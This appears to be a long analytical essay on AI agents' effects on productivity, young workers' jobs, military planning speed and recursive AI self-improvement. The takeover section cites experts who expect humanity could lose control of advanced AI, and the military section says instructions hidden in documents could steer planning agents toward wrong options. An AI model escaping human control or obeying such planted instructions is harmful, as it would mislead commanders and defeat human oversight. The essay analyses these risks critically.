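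| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The bottleneck formula suggests that if a 17.3-fold increase in one part of a job sped up the whole job only 1.3-fold, that part was roughly a quarter of the work. This is only an illustration, since agents can produce long-winded code and more lines do not always mean more progress. But it fits common experience of software projects, where people spend much of their time deciding what to build, reviewing it and preparing it for release.

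The bottleneck formula assumes that AI's output and human effort can't substitute for each other at all. Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model that allows some substitution. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means a 10% fall in the relative cost of AI's output would shift the mix between the two by only about 2.5%. In a simple one-stage model with that elasticity, automating half the work by cost could raise productivity at most 2.5-fold, compared with twofold under the bottleneck formula, so the need for human effort still firmly limits the gain.

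Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications grew in three of the four online stores they examined, including Apple's and Google's, and hardly changed in the other. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out most software that companies write for themselves, and agents could be saving money there.

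Estimates of the national gain depend heavily on how productivity is measured. Suppose software development made up 5% of an economy's costs. If an analyst took the 2.8-fold rise in commits as the productivity gain, the cost of software would fall by 64% and the economy would gain 3.2%. If the analyst used the 1.3-fold rise in releases instead, the cost would fall by 23% and the economy would gain less than 1.2%. An analyst who counted only the use of new applications might find no gain.

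The Pentagon's claimed savings are closer to the commits in this example. A team that writes reports in a fortieth of the time has sped up one step, but the later steps determine whether Congress or a commander gets anything more useful. MIT Sloan, describing the research on GitHub, likewise reports that the effect of AI tools depends on whether they ease later constraints or only speed up one stage.

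### What companies report

A business can use its profits to test whether savings last to the end of the process. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share was flat at 22%.

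Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. The share who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant was also unchanged, at 6%. But 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

The yes-or-no question may explain part of this gap. A company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 4% would count as a "yes" in both years, so the share of companies reporting a gain can stay flat while the gains themselves grow. Competition may also lead companies to pass savings on to customers through lower prices, in which case the country gains even though profits do not change. But organisations probably do lose some of their workers' individual gains when finished work waits for a meeting or a signature.

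Among the 6% with large gains, nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the argument that reorganisation shifts the bottleneck, but the group contains only 92 respondents. Companies that were already well run may also find it easier both to reorganise and to profit. All the answers are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of reorganisation.

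Survey respondents' expectations about AI's effect on jobs have been inaccurate. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Even so, 39% now expect cuts in the year ahead.

### The dispute over young workers

Payroll records are better evidence on jobs than managers' forecasts. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They grouped occupations by exposure, a rating of how much of the work language models could help with or take over. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

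Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them, but not where they mainly used it to help with their own work.

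Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly. The jobs people can do remotely are largely the same ones AI affects, such as programming and financial analysis, so researchers who look only at AI may attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

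Lambert and Schindler tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

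The timing of the fall in junior hiring is also evidence against AI as its cause. The economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. A study by Joshua Mask, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), found lower pay among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

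Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's measure. Before any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap to 15 points, while adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduced it to nine. With education, remote work and interest rates all included, the gap was eight points and no longer statistically significant. Education could be a separate cause of the gap, or AI could be reducing employment in occupations with many graduates because models are best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

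The two studies also measure different things. If a bank cuts hiring at every level, it will employ fewer 23-year-olds, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues would record as a decline. But the junior share of its new hires, which Lambert and Schindler measure, may stay the same. The two causes, remote work and AI, may also be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke office jobs into separate, digital tasks that AI can take over more easily.

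Remote work better explains the start of the decline, since it came before AI. AI is a more plausible contributor to the later decline, because the gap in the payroll data grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Neither study isolates the effect of agents, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures do not show cause and effect.

Fewer junior jobs could raise national output if AI does the work and the young people find other productive jobs, but if they stay unemployed, the country loses what they would have produced. Whatever its cause, the drop in junior jobs may also leave too few people to review agents' work in ten years, because today's beginners would be the reviewers by then, and work already piles up at the review stage.

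### Gains that matter between countries

Agents can benefit a country without making it more powerful. People benefit from finding an application that suits them better, but the government cannot use that benefit to build ships. Three kinds of gain affect competition between states more directly.

The simplest way higher output could strengthen a country's security is by raising tax revenue. A country with an output of $2 trillion a year might collect 30% of that output in tax and spend 2% of it, or $40 billion, on defence. A 1.5% rise in output would add $30 billion a year and bring in about $9 billion in tax, enough to increase the defence budget by more than a fifth. The country would collect less if the profits from agents went to a foreign supplier, or if its tax system relied heavily on wages and agents shifted income from workers to shareholders. A rival that made the same gain would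 have the same extra money to spend.

Industrial capacity determines how many ships, shells and transformers a country can make, and agents have had less chance to affect it. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, only 3% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in manufacturing, against 12% in IT. The bottleneck is physical work. If design, scheduling and paperwork took up a fifth of the time needed to build a frigate, agents that did all of it instantly would speed up construction by only 25%, though that would still be valuable in a long war. Agents could help more where a missing part or a late drawing leaves welders idle. McKinsey's respondents reported cost savings from AI most often in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing, but those answers covered all kinds of AI, not only agents.

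Research output could matter most in the long run, because it raises the productivity of work that agents don't do themselves. Here too, the slowest step limits the gain. If a battery laboratory spends half its time reading, writing code and analysing data, and the other half waiting for cells to charge and discharge, agents can at most double its pace. The limit is much higher in fields where almost all the work is done on computers, such as mathematics and parts of AI research, which is why some people expect runaway growth to begin there. A country also keeps only part of the benefit of its research, since rivals can read what its scientists publish. A new alloy, for example, gives it an advantage only while it can keep the recipe secret or stay ahead of rivals in building the furnaces.

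## Would faster decisions win wars?

The economic gains from agents would take years to strengthen an army. Advocates of agentic warfare expect a more direct benefit, *decision advantage*, which is the ability to understand a situation and act on it sooner or better than an opponent. Agents can already draft some military plans much faster than people can. This speed helps most when deciding is the slow part of an operation and the information is right, conditions that often aren't met in war.

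### The case for speed

The argument that faster decisions win wars usually starts from the *OODA loop* (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to describe combat. For example, a drone films an enemy column on a road (observe). Staff officers work out that the column is heading for a bridge (orient), the commander chooses to destroy the bridge (decide), and aircraft attack it (act). If the column crosses before the aircraft arrive, the commander has to start again. A side that keeps completing the loop first can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that has since changed.

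Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) compares decision advantage to making three chess moves for each one the opponent makes. Scale wants some agents to watch sensors for signs of danger and others to draft options and test them in simulations. By its account, a plan for a whole theatre of war can take two years. In a crisis, staffs often skip simulation because only specialists can run the models, and doing so can take days. Agents could set up thousands of runs from a request in plain English.

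*Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) makes the boldest claim for speed, that moving first will be "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare". Two executives at Scale co-wrote the paper, which discloses their commercial interest. Scale sells AI agent systems and holds the contract for Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype for planning with agents.

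Farnell and Coffey (2024), in the Belfer Center's *AI’s New Frontier in War Planning*, make a more modest case. Agents could predict shortages of fuel and ammunition, re-rank targets as conditions change, and remind planners under stress to consider what the enemy might do. Once a commander had chosen a plan, agents could write the orders, which Farnell and Coffey expect would save hundreds of working hours per planning cycle. They give no test results and acknowledge doubts about how well agents would work when an enemy disrupts communications.

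### Three designs for a smaller staff

Agents might also allow smaller headquarters. Staffs have grown to handle more information, but the extra officers bring diminishing returns and are hard to coordinate, according to Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025). The standard staff dates from Napoleon's time and divides officers into sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), propose three replacements:

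- *Networked Staff.* Each section keeps a small human team and gains its own agent. The intelligence agent might pass likely enemy routes to the artillery agent, which checks them against the ammunition available. The design is fragile if the enemy cuts the links between agents.
- *Relational Staff.* Several clusters of agents each produce a complete plan, perhaps one for holding a valley and another for attacking first. A "switcher", probably the commander, chooses between them. This design needs the fewest people but depends heavily on the switcher's judgement.
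- *Adaptive Staff.* A small team works with planning agents, and operations agents check the drafts against supplies, readiness and enemy movements. Their corrections go back to the planning agents, so the plan keeps changing. Waiting for the next correction could delay a decision.

To assess the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a library of more than 200 texts on Scale's Donovan platform. They asked the models how each staff would perform against a Chinese blockade, a campaign of precision strikes and a landing. Experienced officers discussed the answers in three small workshops. The models also gave each design 90 scores, which averaged 4.39 for the Adaptive Staff, 3.90 for the Relational Staff and 3.59 for the Networked Staff.

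These scores are weak evidence about war. The models were grading written descriptions of designs they had helped to develop, and no staff had to plan under a time limit or against a live opponent. The statistically significant differences show only that the models graded fairly consistently. Jensen and Strohmeyer also claim that smaller staffs produced more workable options faster than traditional staffs did, but the models did not score the traditional design.

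The figures are not entirely consistent. The report says the Adaptive Staff scored highest in every scenario, but the Relational Staff scored higher against a landing, by 4.60 to 4.23. The report also gives the Adaptive Staff an overall score of 4.39, but the mean of its three scenario averages (4.07, 4.40 and 4.23) is 4.23. The same calculation matches the overall scores of the other two designs. The Adaptive Staff would still rank first with 4.23.

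Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose that Strohmeyer works for Scale and that the Pentagon's chief AI office paid for the study. They call the results illustrative. Their main recommendation, that the Pentagon run war games to test competing staff designs against the same threats, is sensible.

### How good are the fast plans?

The US Air Force has tested planning tools more directly in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, a human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three options for striking a set of targets. AI tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, but not all were workable, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*.

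Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Department of Defense said that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, a tool that offered 300 solutions to a problem would include 90 invalid ones, and an officer who checked one solution a minute would need five hours to check all 300.

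In the third experiment, the best tool took less than a minute and 97% of its options were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of theirs were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* points out that the company behind the tool had cleaned and organised the data beforehand. *Может ли искусственный интеллект заменить генералов*, from the Ukrainian agency UNIAN, adds that the people worked under deliberate stress, some of them outside their specialty, and that only one of the six algorithms beat them. The difference in speed is too large for these factors to explain, but they may explain the difference in quality.

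People can also trust a fast plan too much. In a US Army War College war game in July 2025, one team asked the AI system Donovan, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan at an early stage. The plan ignored limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the team nearly lost the game as a result, though they call their evidence anecdotal. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but officers might also check their plans less.

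### Planning is only part of the cycle

Jensen and colleagues describe traditional Western decision cycles as lasting 24 to 72 hours. Suppose a 72-hour cycle consists of 24 hours of planning and 48 hours of scouting, moving troops, loading weapons and attacking. If agents cut planning to one hour, the cycle would still take 49 hours. The force could complete almost three attacks in the time it used to need for two.

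That would be a real gain, but it falls well short of Scale's chess player. Moving three times as often would require a 24-hour cycle. Even if planning were instant, the force would have to halve the time it spent on everything else to achieve that.

The best published figure for staff planning is also much lower than the one in this example. Scale AI's advertisement for an e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, offers to cut planning time by 36%. *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026), a summary of the same material, says that an unnamed research organisation measured the 36% on mission analysis, with plans at least as good as those of the control groups. Mission analysis is one step in planning. If it took six of the 24 hours, the saving would be about two hours, and the cycle would still take almost 70 hours.

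The advocates' best reply is that agents would speed up more than planning. Agents that monitor sensors could shorten scouting, and supply agents could have fuel and weapons ready earlier. Agents could also keep plans current in peacetime, so that a staff facing a surprise attack would not have to start from outdated ones. Saving time in headquarters can help even if an attack starts no sooner, because a battalion that receives its orders 23 hours earlier can use the time to rehearse. The reply is weaker for physical work, because a convoy takes just as long to cross a mountain range whether a person or an agent planned its route.

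### When the information is wrong

Testing more options in simulation helps only if the simulation's assumptions are sound. Suppose planners assume that 60% of their missiles will get through an enemy fleet's defences, when the real figure is 30%. Running a million simulations will give them a precise estimate of how many missiles will hit, but that estimate will be twice the true number.

Advocates can reply that agents make it easy to vary an assumption. A staff could test its plans with 20%, 40% and 60% of missiles getting through, and choose one that works tolerably in all three cases. That is much better than skipping simulation, but someone still has to realise which assumption to question. In another War College exercise, about a Chinese cyberattack, neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan did not raise it. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the instructor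 pointed out the omission.

An enemy will also plant false information. Scale AI warns that decoys, fake signals and instructions hidden in documents could lead an agent to propose wrong but plausible options, which people might approve under time pressure. Faster decisions would not help in that case, because forces would act on the false information sooner.

Agents could help detect deception by checking one sensor against another. An inflatable tank with a heater inside might fool ordinary and thermal cameras, but six hours of drone footage might show that it never moved. A commander who had saved 23 hours on planning could wait for that footage and still complete the cycle in 55 hours instead of 72. Using some of the saved time for checking may therefore be more useful than attacking as early as possible. *Fighting with Data*, an Army War College monograph, similarly predicts that decision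 advantage will depend less on how much information a system can process.

### How an enemy would respond

Opponents can change their behaviour to cancel out a gain in speed. Suppose an enemy missile launcher stops for 20 minutes to fire. An army needs 5 minutes to find it, 15 to decide and 10 for its missile to arrive, so the launcher escapes. If agents cut the decision to 1 minute, the missile arrives after 16 minutes and hits. The enemy's crews then learn to leave after 12 minutes. Now even an instant decision would be too slow, because finding the launcher and getting a missile to it still take 15 minutes.

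The advocates could fairly answer that deciding faster still forces the enemy to hurry, and hurried crews may fire fewer missiles or aim them badly. The army could also look for faster missiles or better sensors, but then its advantage would no longer come mainly from faster decisions.

Attacking the agents themselves could do more damage. CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020) expects well-matched opponents to try to destroy each other's whole system of sensors, communications and weapons. An enemy could jam the links to agents that run in distant data centres, or attack the data centres. Jensen and Strohmeyer add that China might blackmail or kill the few people trained as switchers.

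A traditional headquarters is vulnerable as well, since hundreds of people in one place with many radios are easy to find. A smaller staff can spread out and emit fewer signals, and local models could keep some of its agents running. But if it has cut its experienced planners, nobody can take over when the agents stop working. War on the Rocks therefore suggests that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave the part that coordinates and takes responsibility largely intact.

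### Britain in 1940 and Russia in 1812

Scale's favourite precedent is the Dowding system, which Britain used against German air raids in 1940. Radar operators reported approaching aircraft to an underground "filter room", where staff compared the reports and plotted each raid on a map. Headquarters could then send fighters to meet the bombers instead of using scarce fuel on constant patrols. Stephen Bungay's history *The Most Dangerous Enemy* (2000) also gives the system much of the credit for Britain's victory. Faster command mattered because the bombers were only minutes away, radar gave mostly reliable warning, and the fighters were already fuelled and close by.

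Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 shows the limits of speed. His staff system had helped him move and concentrate large armies faster than his opponents, and he wanted a quick, decisive battle. Dominic Lieven argues in *Russia Against Napoleon* (2009) that Russia's leaders understood this and planned a long war. Their armies retreated, and when Napoleon reached Moscow, the tsar refused to negotiate. Hunger, disease, cold and fighting destroyed most of the invading army, and faster orders would not have fed its horses or made the tsar negotiate.

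Russia's strategy is relevant to a war between the United States and China because large countries can often survive early defeats. SCSP's *Joint Warfighting Concept 2034-44* (2024) observes that since 1750, conventional wars between healthy major powers have lasted from years to decades, although their leaders expected short ones. Advocates of faster decisions can reply that a few days might settle a more limited campaign. If China tried to land troops on Taiwan, for example, a defender who reacted quickly might sink the transport ships before they unloaded. Speed could then decide the landing, though not necessarily any wider war that followed.

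### Which tasks gain most

The bottleneck formula applies to military tasks too, as these invented figures show.

| Task | Whole cycle | Time spent deciding | Cycle with instant decisions | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a drone raid | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 times |
| Organising air strikes | 72 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 1.5 times |
| Preparing a landing | 60 days | 6 days | 54 days | 1.1 times |

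Air defence gains most from faster decisions, because the weapons are ready to fire and a minute's delay can let a missile through. Software can also track hundreds of drones at once, more than a human team could handle. The main danger is misidentification, because a faster system could shoot down an airliner before anyone caught the mistake.

Allocating weapons to targets also suits agents. Matching 40 missiles to 60 targets involves a huge number of combinations, but software can check each one against range, fuel and stocks. The DASH experiments tested problems of this kind. Choosing the targets is harder, because no calculation can settle whether a building is a headquarters or whether destroying it would help end the war. Rerouting supplies falls between these two tasks, because an agent can find a new route in minutes but the benefit depends on how soon a ship or lorry can take it.

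Faster decisions help little in a siege, an occupation or a shipbuilding programme, where the physical or political work takes months or years. Speed helps least in deciding whether to start a war or what peace terms to accept. Taking an extra day over those decisions usually does little harm, and rushing them can make a crisis harder to stop.

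## Could an early lead grow until rivals cannot catch up?

Opponents can often cancel an advantage in speed by changing how they fight. A lead in AI research might be harder to cancel, because agents can help build better agents, which the leader can then use to make further improvements. There is good evidence that agents are speeding up research at one leading company, but much less that this process can sustain itself. The claim that it would let one country dominate all others is still largely conjecture.

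### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. Agents speed up AI research.
2. Faster research produces better agents, which speed it up further.
3. The leader has the best agents, so it pulls away from its rivals.
4. The leader keeps control of its agents.
5. The lead converts into power. Agents design weapons, break into enemy networks and run factories until no rival can resist.

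*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that an early lead could grow until rivals cannot catch up. The writers it cites draw different conclusions from this view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the idea of a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making body at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. In defining the term, Bostrom describes an outcome and does not advise any country to seek it.

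Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States and its allies to seek such a lead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a lead of even a few months could be decisive, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and vastly superhuman ones. Under his plan, once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China and others a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits on the spread of the technology.

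In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that sole possession of superintelligence could give a country an advantage like that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. But they expect rivals to sabotage any country that seeks such a monopoly. RAND's *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre and Predd, 2025) more cautiously treats sudden "wonder weapons" as one possibility that governments should prepare for, alongside slower shifts in power.

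The argument also depends on the fourth premise, that people can keep control of the system. Amadori and colleagues describe another group of experts who expect equally fast progress but think humanity would lose control of what it built. If these experts are right, the first country to build such a system would gain nothing.

### When feedback runs away

Suppose an agent finds a way to train models with less computing power. The company uses the saving to train a better model, which finds another saving. If each gain produces r times as much further gain, an initial gain of 1 grows to:

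1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), when r is below 1

Suppose each round of feedback adds r times as much as the round before. If r is 0.5, the total gain levels off at twice the initial gain, and if r is 0.9, at ten times. If r is 1, every round adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from three quantities. Suppose a small improvement in a model could raise research productivity by 3%, but only half of that gain survives testing and makes it into the next model, while the remaining research problems become 2% harder. The reproduction number, which corresponds to r, is then 1.5/2, or 0.75.

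In Burtsev's simplest model, more money or chips would speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress does not prove runaway feedback. A process that has just crossed the threshold can also look like ordinary acceleration at first.

Even runaway feedback takes time, because each improvement has to reach a new model before it can help with the next. If that takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.5, a gain can grow to at most 2.25 times its original size in a year (1.5 × 1.5). Burtsev also shows that the runaway phase can end. As researchers use up the opportunities in one approach to AI, the remaining problems get harder and the reproduction number falls below 1 again, unless a breakthrough opens up new opportunities.

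### How close is AI research to the threshold?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate with published data. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and follow one trip around the loop:

- *From research to efficiency.* The efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing power they need to reach a given capability, has tripled each year. Research inputs have also roughly tripled, so doubling research effort should double efficiency.
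- *From efficiency to capability.* Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
- *From capability to research.* For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort again. That works out at about 15% more effort per point.

Nobody has measured the last link directly. Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude model available by mid-2026 scored 16 points higher than the one Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and the true figure would be even lower if the engineers overstated the gain, as the researchers think they did.

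At 9%, r is a little under 0.6. Feedback would then make algorithms improve a bit more than twice as fast as without it, but the pace would not keep accelerating.

This result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. In the same formula, that rate lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less and the threshold is higher.

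METR (2026), written by two of the same researchers, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the benefit per point has probably risen since.

### What Anthropic and METR measured

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research AI carries out, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" work if it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

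The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If agents did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Agents also help with much of the other 74%, so the true speed-up could be larger.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence on speed. METR spent 11 weeks examining confidential research, interviewing staff and studying results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of the capabilities index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes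 perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but calls that figure uncertain.

The finding gives a rough estimate of r. Suppose research and growing training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress. Training compute did not grow any faster than before, so research must have become 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9). If AI caused all of the research speedup and the pace has now settled, r is about 0.64. If the pace is still rising, r could be higher and may already exceed 1.

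Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Staff members' estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. People using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model. In May, a METR (2026) review had criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. If researchers did get 12 times as much done, other parts of the process must have limited progress to 1.9 times its earlier pace.

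According to OpenAI, its researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 30% of the team's computing power. These answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that the agents are very valuable and still far from able to replace the team.

### What could make the acceleration fade

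Agents may be making the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that several prominent researchers think agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. If so, the gains will shrink once the easy improvements are gone, unless better agents can make harder ones.

Some improvements also have a limit. If the software that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum speed, perfecting it can only double the speed. Agents may then have to improve other parts of training, such as a model's basic design, where testing an idea takes longer and costs more.

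Data may also limit how far an early lead can grow. Some researchers attribute most apparent progress in algorithms to better training data, and agents might have more trouble producing good examples of diplomacy than of programming. However, agents could help design the exercises that later models learn from.

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. The evidence supports further acceleration better than it supports that date, because an unbroken trend in AI-assisted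 research does not show when people will no longer be needed.

Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The 2025 forecasts predate the acceleration that METR measured.

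### Chips and electricity limit the number of agents

A company can copy an agent's software in minutes, but every running copy needs computing power:

number of agents = computing power set aside for them / computing power each one uses

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026. A rival that stole the same model but had a tenth as many chips for agents could run about 3,000. It would be far behind in a research race, but 3,000 agents skilled at hacking might be enough to attack a power grid.

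Running many agents is already expensive. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use $600 million worth, although supplying them costs OpenAI less than that.

Agents also compete for chips with the experiments they propose. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on training the final versions of models. Most of the rest went to experiments. If a laboratory doubled its agents by taking chips from experiments, it would have twice as many ideas and less computing to test them with. The share of OpenAI's research computing used for coding agents has grown 100-fold, but that growth cannot continue for long. If the share started at 0.1%, it has reached 10% and can grow at most tenfold more.

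The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The country with the best models may not have the most electricity. China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022, twice as much as the United States, according to SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the US president. But spare electricity is of little use without chips, and the memo credited the United States with an edge in chips and the best data centres.

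The best reply to the chip argument is that better algorithms make existing chips do more. If efficiency triples in a year, the same data centre can do three times the work. Agents might also design better chips. But some research suggests new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would gain less from each new algorithm, and the feedback would weaken.

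### Can rivals keep up by copying?

Progress can accelerate without widening the leader's advantage, because rivals can copy the leader. They can read published research, hire the leader's staff, train on its models' answers or steal the models. Burtsev's calculations show that copying can even start a runaway process that no single competitor could sustain. Suppose each gain at one laboratory produces 0.7 as much further gain there, a reproduction number of 0.7, and 0.4 as much at a second laboratory, and the same is true in reverse. Their combined number is 1.1, so progress runs away at both laboratories together.

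Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (quoted in Amadori et al.). This has not come true so far. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026). Anthropic's best model was 54 points ahead of the best from China's Alibaba, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. However, the votes are weak evidence of which model is better at research, and the "subsequent cycles" have only begun.

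Open-weight models make catching up easier because a follower can download one and build on it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The size of the gap since then is less clear. On the Arena leaderboard, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

Comparisons of public models can also understate the lead. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. If open-weight models trail public ones by three months, and a company uses its best model internally for four months before releasing it, the real lag is seven months.

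A leader could extend its lead by keeping its best models private, but it would lose the sales that help pay for chips. Better security would slow theft without reducing sales. Even a successful theft may not produce a quick copy. Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets still needed four years to produce the plutonium and test a bomb of their own. A country that stole a model would likewise need the chips to run it and the staff to improve it.

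### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

If a follower always stays six months behind, its disadvantage depends on how much progress the leader makes in six months. The table shows the leader's advantage at different rates of capability growth, assuming a scale where twice the score means twice as much useful work.

| Leader's capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag |
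|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

At a steady growth rate, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, although the absolute gap grows. If progress accelerates, the ratio grows too, even if the follower stays six months behind. This is the best reason to take Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months seriously.

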